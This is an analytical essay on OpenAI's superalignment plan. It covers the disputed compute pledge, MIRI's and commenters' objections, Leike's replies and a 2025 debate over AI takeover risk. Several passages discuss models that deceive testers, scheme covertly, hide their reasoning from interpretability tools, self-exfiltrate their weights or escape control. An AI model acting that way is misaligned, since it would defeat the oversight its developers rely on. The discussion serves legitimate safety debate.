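The strongest on-the-record evidence is Leike's thread, since he ran the team and knew its budget. He wrote that the team had "sometimes" struggled for compute over the previous few months, but he did not say that OpenAI had broken the 20 percent pledge. All of those months may have come after the fight over Altman's dismissal.

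The direct claim that OpenAI failed to deliver comes from about half a dozen unnamed sources familiar with the team's work. They told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. They said it got its chips from the company's regular budget, which managers revised every quarter.

Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for projects that came up between the quarterly meetings. The sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources also said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn.

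These refusals matter more than the low total. A new team may not be able to use a fifth of a large company's chips in its first year, and this one did not plan to run automated researchers until later, so a slow start would have been consistent with good faith. It is harder to explain why managers refused the team's requests for more compute when, by every source's account, the team was still far below the promised level.

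Five of the sources said that access to compute worsened after the November conflict, but another said that the shortage had affected the team from the beginning. If the shortage was serious from the start, OpenAI probably never set the compute aside. If it became serious only after November, the company may have meant what it said in July and then lost interest when Sutskever lost his influence. The five sources' account is compatible with good faith, but they also said that the team never got close to 20 percent.

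Some caution about the sources is reasonable, because several people who know one small team may be repeating the same budget figure or sharing the same grievance, and Kahn's article quotes no internal document that would let a reader check the numbers. But the sources also had reasons to keep quiet, and told Kahn that they feared for their jobs or their equity. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back vested equity from anyone who criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about that provision, was embarrassed by it and had never enforced it.

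OpenAI gave Kahn no comment and did not immediately respond when Quartz followed up on his story. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did reply publicly to Leike, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn describes the approach they set out as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theories of how to make future ones safe. That is a defensible view of safety research, but it does not answer the complaint about compute. It also differs greatly from the announcement, in which OpenAI deliberately focused on systems far beyond its current models.

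In 2026, Tech Brew relayed a more specific figure from The New Yorker, which reported that the team had received only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. This is consistent with what Kahn's sources had said, although the two magazines may have spoken to some of the same people. The figure also comes from press reporting rather than a published account of OpenAI's spending.

If such a figure is a share of everything OpenAI was running at the time, the table above helps show how far the company would have fallen short. On the most natural reading of the pledge, a block that began at 20 percent would still have been around 8 percent after a year of growth at the assumed rate, so the team would have received at most a quarter of what it was due. On the least generous reading, "5 percent a year", the block would have shrunk to about 2 percent by then, and OpenAI would have come fairly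 close to its promise. The age of the chips would make either shortfall worse, because an old GPU does less work than a new one.

Musk's lawsuit, which claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its original nonprofit mission, has not settled whether the company honoured its compute pledge. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the three-week trial made private journals, text messages and emails public, and that the judge accepted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Neither OpenAI's victory nor Sutskever's complaints about Altman show whether the team received the promised compute, since neither KTVU's report nor Observer's account of Sutskever's testimony gives a figure for it.

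### What the pledge was worth as evidence

Ladish's argument was reasonable in July 2023, when OpenAI had just publicly volunteered a large share of its compute, but he could not yet know whether the company would deliver it. A company gives up very little on the day it promises compute, and it can benefit at once. The promise was already helping OpenAI to recruit, since McAleese was offering applicants a huge number of GPUs each.

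OpenAI could have made the promise much harder to break by stating how much compute it had, setting a schedule and letting someone outside the company check the deliveries. Without these details, even people on the team could not tell exactly what OpenAI owed them.

Habryka was right to be wary, but the outcome doesn't fit his economic argument very well. He had said that the pledge made commercial sense because better control of AI systems sells products. If OpenAI's managers had believed that about this team's research, they would have had a selfish reason to give it the compute. Their reported refusals suggest that they saw better uses for it. This fits Mowshowitz's point that a company's own interests lead it to spend too little on preventing a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. It also means that giving the team the compute would have been a real sacrifice, as Ladish thought.

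The evidence of good faith is stronger for Leike. He told Habryka that he would put progress on the problem first, worked on the unprofitable topics he had named, and resigned when he could no longer get the research done. But he could not guarantee the compute, because other executives controlled the budget.

By 2026 Altman was telling The New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety. In the same interview, which Tech Brew quoted, he promised only that the company would continue "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

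Mowshowitz, who had written "Bravo" in 2023, returned to the pledge in *OpenAI #16* (2026), where he wrote in a heading that superalignment "was always fake". He wrote that the promise had been valuable, that people had relied on it, and that OpenAI had "massively broken" it and was now trying to make everyone forget. He said he is especially enraged when people volunteer a promise, let others act on it, and then fail to deliver because it was never realistic. Someone had once done this to him over the funding for a new company, after he had given up other opportunities and damaged a friendship that took years to repair, though he admitted that he should have seen it coming.

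## What did MIRI's researchers say about the plan?

MIRI's researchers said very little about superalignment when OpenAI announced it. They had already argued against the basic idea after OpenAI published an earlier version of the plan in 2022, titled "Our approach to alignment research". Yudkowsky and Soares argued against the idea again in a 2025 book.

### Praise for having a plan

Late in 2022 their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote a LessWrong post to share a point Yudkowsky wanted to make. Soares helped edit it and endorsed its main points. The two men offered "strong support" for OpenAI's decision to state its plan in public but disagreed with the plan itself, which Bensinger summed up as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI".

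Bensinger argued that a company deserves credit for publishing a plan even if its critics reject it, because writing the plan down forces the company to put its most important assumptions in one place, where people can notice that two of them conflict or that new evidence has overturned one. He said companies can also compete to have the most sensible plan. He accepted that a company might blur some details, for example to avoid giving away ideas for making AI more capable, but he wanted something more concrete than a promise to build AGI and be especially conscientious once it existed.

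He then challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had any plan, even a secret one, better or worse than OpenAI's. Soares guessed that individual employees had plans, or parts of plans, but that their companies had not agreed on one.

Bensinger admitted that these impressions might be wrong, since MIRI had not shown a draft to any of the three companies. Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where his challenge also appeared, thought MIRI should have. One argued that people who do this work for a living, and whom the community takes seriously whatever they write, could easily have asked the companies first. Bensinger replied that he wanted people to feel free to criticise AI companies without clearing it with them, and offered to publicise replies from Anthropic or DeepMind staff.

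When someone on LessWrong asked what MIRI's own plan was, a MIRI staff member answered that it did not currently have one for solving alignment. MIRI had committed fully to a set of research directions from 2017 to 2020, had concluded in late 2020 that they were progressing too slowly, and now tried to make sure that any idea with even a "tiny scrap of hope" got funding. The staff member thought a plan was crucial for organisations trying to build AGI, and MIRI was not trying to build it. That distinction is reasonable, but MIRI was still rejecting OpenAI's solution without having one of its own.

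### The objections came from readers

Bensinger did not explain why MIRI expected OpenAI's approach to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares were considering writing up their views, but they first asked readers to write up their own, hoping this would make a write-up from MIRI unnecessary. Yudkowsky also asked readers to note anything they were repeating from MIRI. Most of the detailed objections under the post are therefore the readers' own.

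Leike thanked people for their critiques in the comments, said he would be very excited to see more, and pointed them to his essay on why he was optimistic. He didn't expect the essay to persuade most people there, but thought it would give them more to criticise.

One reader spent about two hours on a list of thirteen points, then deleted one as a reminder not to treat such a list as complete. The reader's biggest objection was that OpenAI was relying on trial and error, which is safe only if the approach will almost certainly work or a failure will give clear warning before it does irreparable harm. OpenAI also seemed to assume that it would have time to align each model before a more capable one arrived, and the reader saw no sign of a procedure for holding the next model back.

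The reader wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a system that would force it to change course if the predictions failed. The reader acknowledged taking this point more or less directly from MIRI. Yudkowsky asked Leike something similar the following July.

The reader argued that if there was enough time to solve alignment with AI assistants, there must also be enough time to solve it without them. Someone objected that the assistants might make the difference by speeding up alignment research more than capabilities research. The reader agreed that the original claim was false and replaced it with a narrower one.

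Another commenter framed the problem in terms of probability. Developers can select models only by how they behave. If a model is intelligent enough to know this, and good behaviour is its only route to release, it will behave well whether or not it shares its developers' goals. The commenter wrote this as:

P(behaves well | aligned and intelligent) ≈ P(behaves well | misaligned and intelligent)

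Good behaviour is evidence of alignment only to the extent that aligned models are more likely to show it than misaligned ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate model in a hundred is aligned, and that a misaligned model has an even chance of failing each of ten independent tests. A model that passes all ten is then about ten times as likely to be aligned as misaligned. But if misaligned models can recognise the tests and always pass, the odds remain 99 to 1 against alignment, however many tests the developers run. Tests of intelligence avoid this problem because a model can't fake the ability to solve a hard problem.

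Someone replied that, judging from conversations with people who work on language models, OpenAI probably expected a model to become useful for research long before it could deceive people in this way. The argument about probabilities would then be correct but irrelevant to the first automated researchers. It would matter only if doing good alignment research takes roughly the same abilities as deceiving the people testing the model.

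### Yudkowsky's question

In July 2023 Yudkowsky asked Leike on Twitter: "How will you tell if you're failing, or not making progress fast enough?"

In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced, Leike answered that the team would "stare at the empirical data as it's coming in". He said the team could measure progress on separate parts of its research, such as scalable oversight, and see how well the alignment of GPT-5, the planned successor to GPT-4, turned out. It would also closely monitor how quickly the technology was developing.

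Another user asked whether this meant that GPT-5 would require the kind of alignment a superintelligence needs. Leike didn't think so. But GPT-5 would be more capable than GPT-4, so its alignment would indicate whether the team was making progress.

The exchange ends there. A brief search turned up no other comment on superalignment from Yudkowsky, Soares or Bensinger that month, though they may have made some.

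Christiano had suggested that a realistic system would combine different kinds of supervision, and that developers would adjust the mixture as they learned what worked and what was risky. Mowshowitz was "rather confident" that Yudkowsky was screaming at this idea, and he objected to it himself. He thought that existing techniques would largely stop working at some level of capability, so developers would have to get alignment right on the first try. Yudkowsky may well have thought the same, but this reasoning comes from Mowshowitz.

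### Could GPT-5 show whether the plan was working?

Mowshowitz thought it would be "fatal" to measure superalignment by the alignment of current models. OpenAI itself said its existing methods would not scale, so success with GPT-5 might show nothing about a superintelligence, or even about the human-level researcher that OpenAI wanted to align first.

Mowshowitz added that a poor result could mislead the team too. Some methods might fail on GPT-5 only because it was not yet capable enough to carry them out. His example was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. He expected it to work, if at all, only on models capable enough to follow the procedure but not to get around it. A team testing such a method could see it fail harmlessly, then succeed, then fail dangerously as its models improved.

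In a reply under Mowshowitz's article, Leike agreed that making GPT-5 more aligned would not solve superintelligence alignment. But he said his team was trying to align a human-level researcher, and its techniques had to start working on a less capable system first. He thought GPT-5 was a good candidate, and that the team needed evidence from real systems.

Leike's answer is stronger if he was aiming to align a system not far beyond GPT-5, because a team learns more from testing a model the closer it is to the one they hope to align. He was relying on a later, AI-assisted stage of research to close the remaining gap to superintelligence, so GPT-5 did not have to resemble a superintelligence to be a useful test.

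It is also a better answer about failure, which Yudkowsky had asked about, than about success. If the team could not align GPT-5, it would have had good reason to doubt that its methods would work on a more capable model. Mowshowitz was right that some methods might improve later, but a team that excused every bad result this way would never discover it was failing. Good behaviour from GPT-5 would have been much weaker evidence of success, because the pessimists' main fear was that models would behave well until they were capable enough to get away with behaving badly. Progress on interpretability, or on catching deliberately misaligned models, would have been more relevant to that fear.

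Leike didn't say what result on any of his measures would make the team conclude that it was failing. Ladish had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's earlier plan, in which OpenAI promised to document how current ideas succeed or why they fail but didn't explain how the team would decide that an idea had failed.

Mowshowitz had less trouble with monitoring the speed of the technology. He thought it made sense to compare capabilities with progress on alignment, since the more capable AI becomes, the more a company needs to ask whether to stop. But he cautioned that capabilities might jump unexpectedly. OpenAI disbanded the team before GPT-5 came out, so the team never made the measurement Leike had proposed.

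### A dangerous subject for an AI to study

A LessWrong commenter called orthonormal raised a different objection and was surprised that nobody else had. An AI doing alignment research has to think about how AI systems go wrong, including deception, its overseers' blind spots, and ways for a model to hide its thoughts from interpretability tools. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, it would already have studied what it needed to know to escape control.

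The commenter also worried about the "Waluigi effect", the idea that teaching a model a good trait also teaches it what the opposite trait looks like, which makes the opposite easier to bring out. For example, training an AI to treat deception as wrong might also give it a detailed model of a deceiver.

For contrast, orthonormal pointed to MIRI's idea of a "pivotal act", a single action that would stop anyone from building AGI and leave more time for alignment research. Developers would build an AI that was superhuman in some branches of engineering but not in general, and have it carry out a task people had chosen. One example was to find the largest clusters of AI chips and safely melt them down. The argument for this approach is that an AI that thinks about engineering has less occasion to think about its developers' minds, though the task sounds far more alarming than writing research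 papers.

This was orthonormal's account of MIRI's reasoning, but it fits what the MIRI staff member had written under Bensinger's post. The staff member recommended that frontier AI companies aim for the pivotal act that would be easiest to align, and quoted Yudkowsky's principle that the first AGI should do as little as possible. On this principle, the safest plan is the one requiring "the least dangerous cognition" from the AI, even if another plan involves fewer risky-looking actions in the physical world. For example, designers might prefer an AI that usually looks for solutions within one field and needs permission to search across all of them.

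One commenter saw a huge difference between believing that humanity needs a pivotal act and recommending one to capabilities researchers. Such an act would require very good judgement, and the commenter thought those researchers had shown they lacked it by choosing to work on capabilities.

The main reply to orthonormal was that automating alignment research takes a much weaker AI than disabling the world's AI chips against opposition. An automated researcher would only have to make all previous alignment work obsolete, which a system with roughly human abilities might manage, while disabling the chips would take a vastly superhuman one. The commenter noted that people already do alignment research but don't invent decisive new weapons, and took this as a sign that the research is easier. The commenter guessed that using a less intelligent system would add more safety than keeping an AI away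 from dangerous subjects. The commenter also argued that trying to develop that much power would be extremely "toxic", since other people would have every reason to feel threatened.

Someone else replied that the pivotal acts most likely to work would not be antisocial, and that it might be possible to design one that respected many people's preferences. The commenter defending alignment research had no such objection to milder ideas, like designing an AI that people could fully understand, but doubted they were feasible.

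I find the reply persuasive as a comparison between the two tasks, but it does not show that alignment research is safe. It also depends on human-level research being enough. Leike acknowledged part of the danger, writing that an AI could gain undue power by doing alignment research in bad faith. Mowshowitz thought a trustworthy AI researcher would need an unusually high degree of alignment, because errors would be hard to notice and the AI would have to understand what alignment meant to give it to another system.

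A possible compromise is to use narrower tools. In his essay on optimism, Leike had described a theorem-proving engine that takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof or a counterexample. A simple program could check each proof, so nobody would have to trust the engine. Mowshowitz agreed that the engine would be useful and could be safe, but asked why OpenAI then described its goal as a human-level researcher. Someone in the discussion with orthonormal similarly suggested leaving the important decisions to people and giving them specialised AI tools.

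Such tools may not speed up research enough. One participant thought that OpenAI's plan would eventually require AI to multiply human researchers' output by 10 to 100, rather than by 1.5 to 4. He or she guessed that this would mean letting AI systems work largely on their own for long stretches. Leike's aim of automating 99 percent or more of the tasks also suggests that the plan needs the larger speedup.

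### What Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its central claim, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Chapter 11, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", is about how AI companies approach alignment. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 11*, one of the questions it answers is whether people can simply direct AI to solve alignment.

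MIRI's researchers answered that an AI able to solve what they call "strong superalignment" would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". They argued that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem and, if it were honest, would tell its developers so. The developers would need an AI more intelligent than humanity's geniuses, which they could not trust until they had already solved alignment. The charge of circularity is old, but the premise that the problem requires more than human genius is what rules out Leike's human-level researcher.

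The book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, describes superalignment as an attempt to have AI do "our alignment homework for us", and notes that the idea outlived OpenAI's team. One of the people behind that team moved to Anthropic, which in the MIRI researchers' view now makes a similar idea a central part of its strategy. The supplement also argues that people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. Researchers who noticed a flaw could ask the AI for another proposal, but repeating this might only lead to one too complicated for them to find its flaws.

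Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies would respond well to warnings. They imagine a young AI that has not yet thought of deceiving anyone and tells its developers that it will betray them when it matures. The developers blame alarmist writing in its training data and train it to stop saying such things, which in effect teaches it to deceive them. This story is not evidence, but it describes a real way that developers could remove a warning and leave its cause in place.

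The supplement is much harsher than the 2022 post. Bensinger had praised OpenAI for having a plan and wanted its rivals to do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares now wrote that AI companies had so far shown only vague aspirations, or plans that fell apart as soon as somebody questioned them.

MIRI's researchers argue that alignment requires exceptional intelligence, pointing out that scientists have made only a little progress in seventy years towards understanding how to craft intelligence. Mowshowitz had rejected a similar argument in 2023. He saw no strong evidence that a lack of intelligence was holding alignment back, since so few people were working on it and they had not seriously tried most of the easier ideas. If he is right, a large number of human-level AI researchers could achieve a good deal.

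### A reply to the book

joshc (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, made the most detailed case for such researchers in direct reply to the book. He thought an AI takeover plausible, but put Yudkowsky's estimate at more than 98 percent and argued that the book's arguments fit any probability from 10 to 90 percent.

In a footnote to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, joshc responded to the claim about geniuses. He thought developers needed AI agents they could trust with machine-learning research that would take a human expert a year, not an AI that could outdo humanity's best minds. Thousands of such agents working together might achieve more than any genius, he argued, and he asked why a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

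He imagined developers training agents on 12-month research tasks while they could still check the results. Those agents would then build a system that people could trust with 24-month tasks, and that system would build a better one in turn. The weaker agents could supervise the stronger system by pooling their work or by withholding some answers from it. For example, they could ask it to forecast historical events and grade its forecasts against the recorded outcomes, which it would have no access to.

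The book's main argument, as joshc understood it, is that nobody can predict what an AI will do once it has far more power than it had in training. He agreed that this would be a serious problem for an AI in charge of an army. But he saw less reason to expect a sudden change in an agent that had learned to follow instructions on one-year research tasks and was then given more of them. He granted that early agents might scheme against their developers anyway, but objected that Yudkowsky and Soares seemed so sure they would.

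Vaniver, a LessWrong commenter, replied that the book already addressed joshc's argument and that joshc was assuming what he needed to prove, because training rewards what an overseer can see, and his plan needs a sharp overseer before anyone has one. joshc later agreed that he should not have left his answer to the book's actual argument in a footnote.

In the discussion that followed, one critic made the better objection that even if alignment had a 98 percent chance of surviving each step from one AI to the next, the risk of losing it would accumulate. At that rate, alignment has about an 82 percent chance of surviving ten steps and a slightly less than even chance of surviving 35. joshc's answer to this kind of worry was that the AI labour available for supervision would grow along with the AI's capabilities, and that partly aligned systems could help build better aligned ones. If so,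 later steps might repair earlier mistakes, and assuming a fixed rate of loss would be misleading.

Another commenter doubted that a one-year research task is as limited as it sounds. A person who spends a year on research must constantly work out why something failed and what to try next. An agent that can do this can probably reason about anything, including why it is following instructions and what it could do if it stopped. It might then encounter a drastically new situation just by thinking, even if its assigned work stayed the same. This seems to me the strongest objection to joshc's argument, because his case for trusting the agent depends on its later work being similar to its training.

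They also disagreed about how confident anyone could be. Vaniver's side compared joshc to someone who thinks all ten digits are equally likely to be the last digit of 139 factorial (the product of every whole number from 1 to 139). The product includes 10, so it must end in zero, and anyone who notices this stops being uncertain. On this view, Yudkowsky may have noticed something similar about AI. joshc replied that none of the arguments for doom seemed to him nearly that simple.

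By 2025 the debate could draw on experiments. A critic cited tests in which OpenAI's models had acted covertly against instructions. joshc answered that this happened rarely in most of the tests, and that in his experience models that rarely schemed usually reported on one another, so developers could use them as monitors. One of the experimenters agreed that current models were not consistent schemers. But training had reduced the behaviour without eliminating it, and he warned that even if developers reduced the measured rate to zero, they would not know whether they had solved the problem. joshc conceded that it was unclear how well the training methods would scale, and said he did not have time to continue.

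## Must a safe AGI exist before the plan can begin?

The objection that critics raised most often in July 2023 was that OpenAI's plan was circular. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. An AI that can do alignment research as well as a person would be an AGI.
2. Nobody can trust an AGI with alignment research until somebody has aligned it.
3. So OpenAI would need an aligned AGI before its plan could begin, and how to align an AGI is what the plan was supposed to find out.

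OpenAI had already accepted that it could not trust an unaligned automated researcher. It presented training, validation and stress tests as the steps needed "to align the first automated alignment researcher". But its goal was to align a superintelligence, and it treated aligning the human-level researcher as a smaller job to finish first. The plan is circular only if the two jobs are the same or about equally hard.

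Connor Leahy thought OpenAI had the order wrong. He called the plan fundamentally flawed because the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone could compel it to work on safety, according to *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’*, a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post. In a longer extract reproduced by Mowshowitz, Leahy said, "You have to solve alignment before you build human-level intelligence," because otherwise the builders will by default have no control over it. On X, he summarized the plan as "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment". Mowshowitz wasn't sure how unfair that summary was and settled on "Non-zero, not entirely."

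Leahy thought a sufficiently clever plan of this kind might work, but that such plans do not work by default. He saw nothing in the announcement that made him feel better about this one.

Mowshowitz asked what made OpenAI think it could align the first AGI. As he saw it, OpenAI would be working on relatively easy problems in the hope that this would help with the hard ones. He thought that made sense only if the easy problems were the bottleneck. He found this plausible, because solving them might let researchers test many more solutions to the hard problems, and do so faster.

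### How hard is the first researcher to align?

Leike replied on X that alignment "is not binary". He thought it was much easier to make a roughly human-level AI aligned enough to work on the problem than to solve the problem once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point and thanked him for making it explicit.

Leike told Wiblin that when he started out in alignment research, the idea of a less intelligent system aligning a vastly more intelligent one had seemed daunting. He later realised that developers only had to align a system about as smart as the best alignment researchers. He called such a system a "minimal viable product", the business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job.

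He gave Filan some reasons this would be easier. A superintelligence could do almost anything, so its developers would have to make it behave well on every kind of task. The researcher would only have to behave well on the much narrower range of tasks in alignment research. People would also want far more confidence in a superintelligence than they could get from a set of experiments.

The automated researcher could also be less efficient than a commercial product. The performance that developers give up to make a system safer is called the alignment tax. A company selling a chatbot has to keep this tax low, because customers will leave for a more capable rival. An automated researcher has no customers, and the only real alternative is hiring more people. Leike was therefore willing to train it in ways that held back its abilities, such as giving it feedback on each step of its work instead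 of only on the final result.

Filan put a sharper version of the circularity objection to him. Filan said that a good alignment researcher has to be creative, make plans and understand in detail how AI systems go wrong, and that an AI with all of those abilities sounds dangerous in itself. He asked whether any problems would be left for such an AI to solve if developers could already align it.

Leike answered that the automated researcher would not need long-term goals. People could give it small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment, and then combine the results. Filan objected that nobody can choose the next experiment well without keeping the larger aim in mind. Leike proposed stating that aim in the system's instructions and having a person judge at once whether its suggestion looked good, rather than waiting years to reward the system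 if the project succeeded.

A system can have knowledge of a four-year goal without having been trained to pursue one. But this distinction becomes harder to maintain as the system takes over more of the work. Leike wanted to automate at least 99 percent of the tasks, and a system that does this much will choose many of its own next steps.

Mowshowitz had complained that aligning the first AGI would leave the hard problem of how "a dumber thing can align a smarter thing". Leike replied in a comment under the article that if the smartest humans could solve that problem, an AI as smart as they are should be able to solve it too. If they could not, he argued, no plan that depends on people would work either.

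The dilemma is a fair challenge to critics who say only that a human-level AI would not be clever enough. They have to accept that people are not clever enough either, as MIRI's researchers later did. But someone who thinks no human could solve the problem can just as well conclude that companies should stop building more powerful AI. Leike also assumed that an AI able to solve the problem would try to, while Leahy feared that it would do something else.

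### Can developers hit human level and stay there?

Leahy still worried about how OpenAI would ensure that the system was "human level and no more", and said his opinion of the plan depended on the answer. Mowshowitz also thought the target was narrow. A system that fell short would be useless for the purpose, while OpenAI would be unable to align one that overshot and might not realise this until too late. He also doubted that "human-level" described anything real, since an AI's strengths and weaknesses are so different from a person's.

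Leike thought language models had moved fairly slowly through the range of human ability, which he found reassuring. On many tasks short enough for the model to take in at once, GPT-4 was better than some people and worse than others, and he put it overall at about the level of a well-read undergraduate. Developers could use scaling laws, which predict how performance improves as models grow, to be ready when models became useful for alignment. Since models are far better than people at some things and far worse at others, he did not expect one to match a human researcher exactly, but he did expect a period in which models, if sufficiently aligned, would be very useful for alignment research.

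On this view, a model needs to become good at research before it becomes good at things that make it dangerous. Leike told Filan that a model that knows many facts is not particularly scary. He worried more about models that could lie consistently, and about self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a computer elsewhere by getting past its developer's security or persuading an engineer to help. He wanted developers to measure these abilities and compare them with how much the model helped with alignment research.

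Wiblin asked Leike what would happen if the dangerous abilities came first, since breaking out of a laboratory and causing enormous damage might be easier than aligning AI. Leike was "pretty optimistic" that people would get a lot of useful work out of models before then, but said nobody could be sure without measuring. He said ordinary security would make escape harder for a while, but at some point developers would have to show that the system was not trying to escape.

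That admission brings part of the circularity back. If a model that can do the research can also escape, then before its developers can safely put it to work, they need good evidence that it won't try to. They don't need a complete solution to alignment, but they can't rely only on models learning to do the research before they learn to escape.

Even a system that started at human level might not stay there. When a LessWrong commenter raised this, someone replied that OpenAI presumably wouldn't let the system modify itself. The commenter answered that it might not have to. People used to be bad at addition and became good at it, with the same brains, by inventing positional notation, in which a digit's value depends on its place in the number. An AI that seemed human-level might also discover a new way of thinking that took it well beyond people.

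Leike told Filan that a fast takeoff, in which AI improves very rapidly, was "reasonably likely". He mentioned AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and other game-playing systems that had improved a lot from one week to the next as possible parallels. This seems to conflict with what he told Mowshowitz, but both could be true. Models might take years to pass through the range of human ability and then leave it within weeks. The team would then have some time to use models of roughly human ability, but perhaps not much. Leike wanted automated alignment researchers ready before a fast takeoff, because people could never keep up with one.

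### Is a million copies still human-level?

To keep up with a fast takeoff, Leike wanted automated researchers that could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". A thousand years is about 52,000 weeks, so this would take at least 52,000 copies working at human speed, or 52 copies working a thousand times faster. Each copy might be no smarter than a good researcher, but it is hard to call the whole group human-level.

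One LessWrong commenter thought somebody might manage to build a single human-level system that did alignment research safely. But the commenter said no one had any idea how to run many copies safely at superhuman speed, and that directing such a group to work on the alignment problem would itself require a solution to it.

Another commentator disagreed, arguing that the process can start without a full solution if a human-level AI can invent ways to align other human-level AIs and people can check its proposals more easily than they could invent them. The aligned systems can then replace people as supervisors and repeat the process.

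The pessimist was happy to have many copies of a mind that was known to be fully aligned, with values like those of a human mind copied into a computer. But developers train current models without understanding how they work. The pessimist argued that when developers call such a model aligned, they only mean that a single copy behaves safely at human speed. A million copies running a thousand times faster would be a different system, and any plan it produced for aligning superintelligence would be much more likely to get everyone killed than to solve the problem.

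The other commenter asked why the copies had to run a thousand times faster, since that would make them superintelligent more or less by definition. The commenter also struggled to see how a million human-level minds could take over if they had no long-term memory and could not communicate. The commenter thought copied human minds were the worse choice because they would almost certainly want to escape, and, like others on the forum, suggested using narrower AI tools.

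The objection about speed is reasonable, but by the arithmetic above, slower copies would just mean that Leike needs more of them. Restricting the copies' memory and communication would make them safer but worse at research, which depends on remembering what failed last month and telling colleagues about it. A company in a hurry would have a strong reason to relax those restrictions.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's article was less worried, arguing that a misaligned model would lie only about specific things that are difficult to check, so people could still get useful research from it and use that research to improve alignment. The commenter also argued that a human-level model could not easily lie to people or coordinate its lies across many copies of itself.

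### Do flaws pass from one model to the next?

Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's step-by-step route to superintelligence to a game of telephone. He expected that if A aligned B, B aligned C and C aligned D, flaws would carry over from one system to the next. Each system would be less capable than the one it was trying to align, so he thought things would by default only get worse.

Suppose alignment were a single quantity and each system passed on 95 percent of it to the next. After ten steps, about 60 percent would be left. If developers repaired half of the damage each time, so that 97.5 percent survived each step, about 78 percent would be left. A 5 percent loss might not look alarming when it happened, and Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could measure alignment well enough to notice it.

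Leike thought this picture was wrong and offered a comparison with compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into instructions a processor can run. Programmers usually write a modern compiler in a high-level language, so they need a compiler to produce their compiler. They avoid circularity by first writing a very basic compiler directly in machine code, then using it to compile a better version written mostly in the new language, and continuing from there. Leike wrote that it would be "insane" to build all the features of a modern compiler in machine code.

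In the same way, people would only have to align the first automated researcher themselves. Leike argued that if B then invents a better alignment technique and people use it to align C, they are using B's idea, not really B itself. In his example, a model trained with RLHF might suggest a change to the method that greatly reduces hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The developers could then go back to the original model and train it with the improved method. The result would be better aligned than the model that suggested the change, and would not inherit that model's flaws.

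If this is right, alignment can improve from step to step, and nothing like the 95 percent calculation applies. The argument works well for ideas that people can test, such as a way to make a model hallucinate less. It works less well if the model has hidden a weakness in the technique. Compilers can have a similar problem. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how a compiler could copy a secret back door into each new version of itself, even if the programmers' own code was clean.

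The compiler reply also covers only part of OpenAI's plan. Under scalable oversight, B would help people judge C's answers, and C would learn from those judgements. B would then contribute more than an idea, and its mistakes could end up in C's training. Filan described how people might accidentally train an assistant to write criticisms that merely sound good. With its help, they would become even better at rewarding whatever sounds good, and would train the next system that way. Leike agreed that this was an important worry and one of the key things the team had to work out. He hoped to measure it with the planned stress tests.

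Leike also expected people to intervene at every stage. He told Wiblin that people would examine the first automated researcher's results, publish them and ask others whether they were a good idea, rather than simply press a button, read the AI's instructions and hope for the best. Automated tools would also monitor the AI as it worked. These checks would make the early steps much safer than a game of telephone, in which nobody can check the original message. The later steps are a bigger problem. Leike told Filan that he wanted people to stay in control long after they had stopped understanding everything the systems did, but he did not explain how they would correct mistakes they could not understand.

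### Was it capabilities research?

Other critics worried more about what OpenAI would have to build along the way than about whether the plan would work. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch who would briefly run OpenAI that November, joked that OpenAI was starting to do alignment research. He said it was "actually not a bad approach", but noted that the company was responding to the danger of more capable AI by building it faster.

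Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, was puzzled by the focus on automated alignment researchers because building one seemed to her basically the same as building AGI, "which is just capabilities". She asked why OpenAI did not work directly on the training, validation and stress tests. Brian Chau replied that OpenAI assumed AI would soon be improving itself, in which case it was very important for it to work on alignment too. Mowshowitz worried that the project was "capabilities in disguise", whether or not anyone intended it to be.

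They had some reason to think so, because OpenAI had written that its goal was "to build" the automated researcher. But Leike told Mowshowitz that it would not be helpful for his team to speed up automated research, and that its job was to align the researcher, not to build it. This is very close to what Belrose had asked for, and it is a good defence of the team, though less so of OpenAI, which employed many other people to make its models more capable.

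Leike had written in his earlier essay that automated machine-learning research "will happen anyway", because researchers would surely try it as soon as it was feasible. Jeffrey Ladish found this a strange response. He agreed that if AI research assistants already existed and were pushing AI forward, people might as well use them for alignment. But he saw little difference between an AI that does alignment research and one that does capabilities research, and not much of a gap between either and AGI, so he thought OpenAI would have very little time left once it had its automated researcher. In his view, Leike had not explained why this was acceptable when the tool might hurt more than it helped.

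Mowshowitz was blunter. Leike had made the point in an essay about his optimism, but Mowshowitz thought it was an argument for "deep pessimism". If companies were going to use automated researchers to improve capabilities as soon as they could, he wanted OpenAI to avoid making that feasible.

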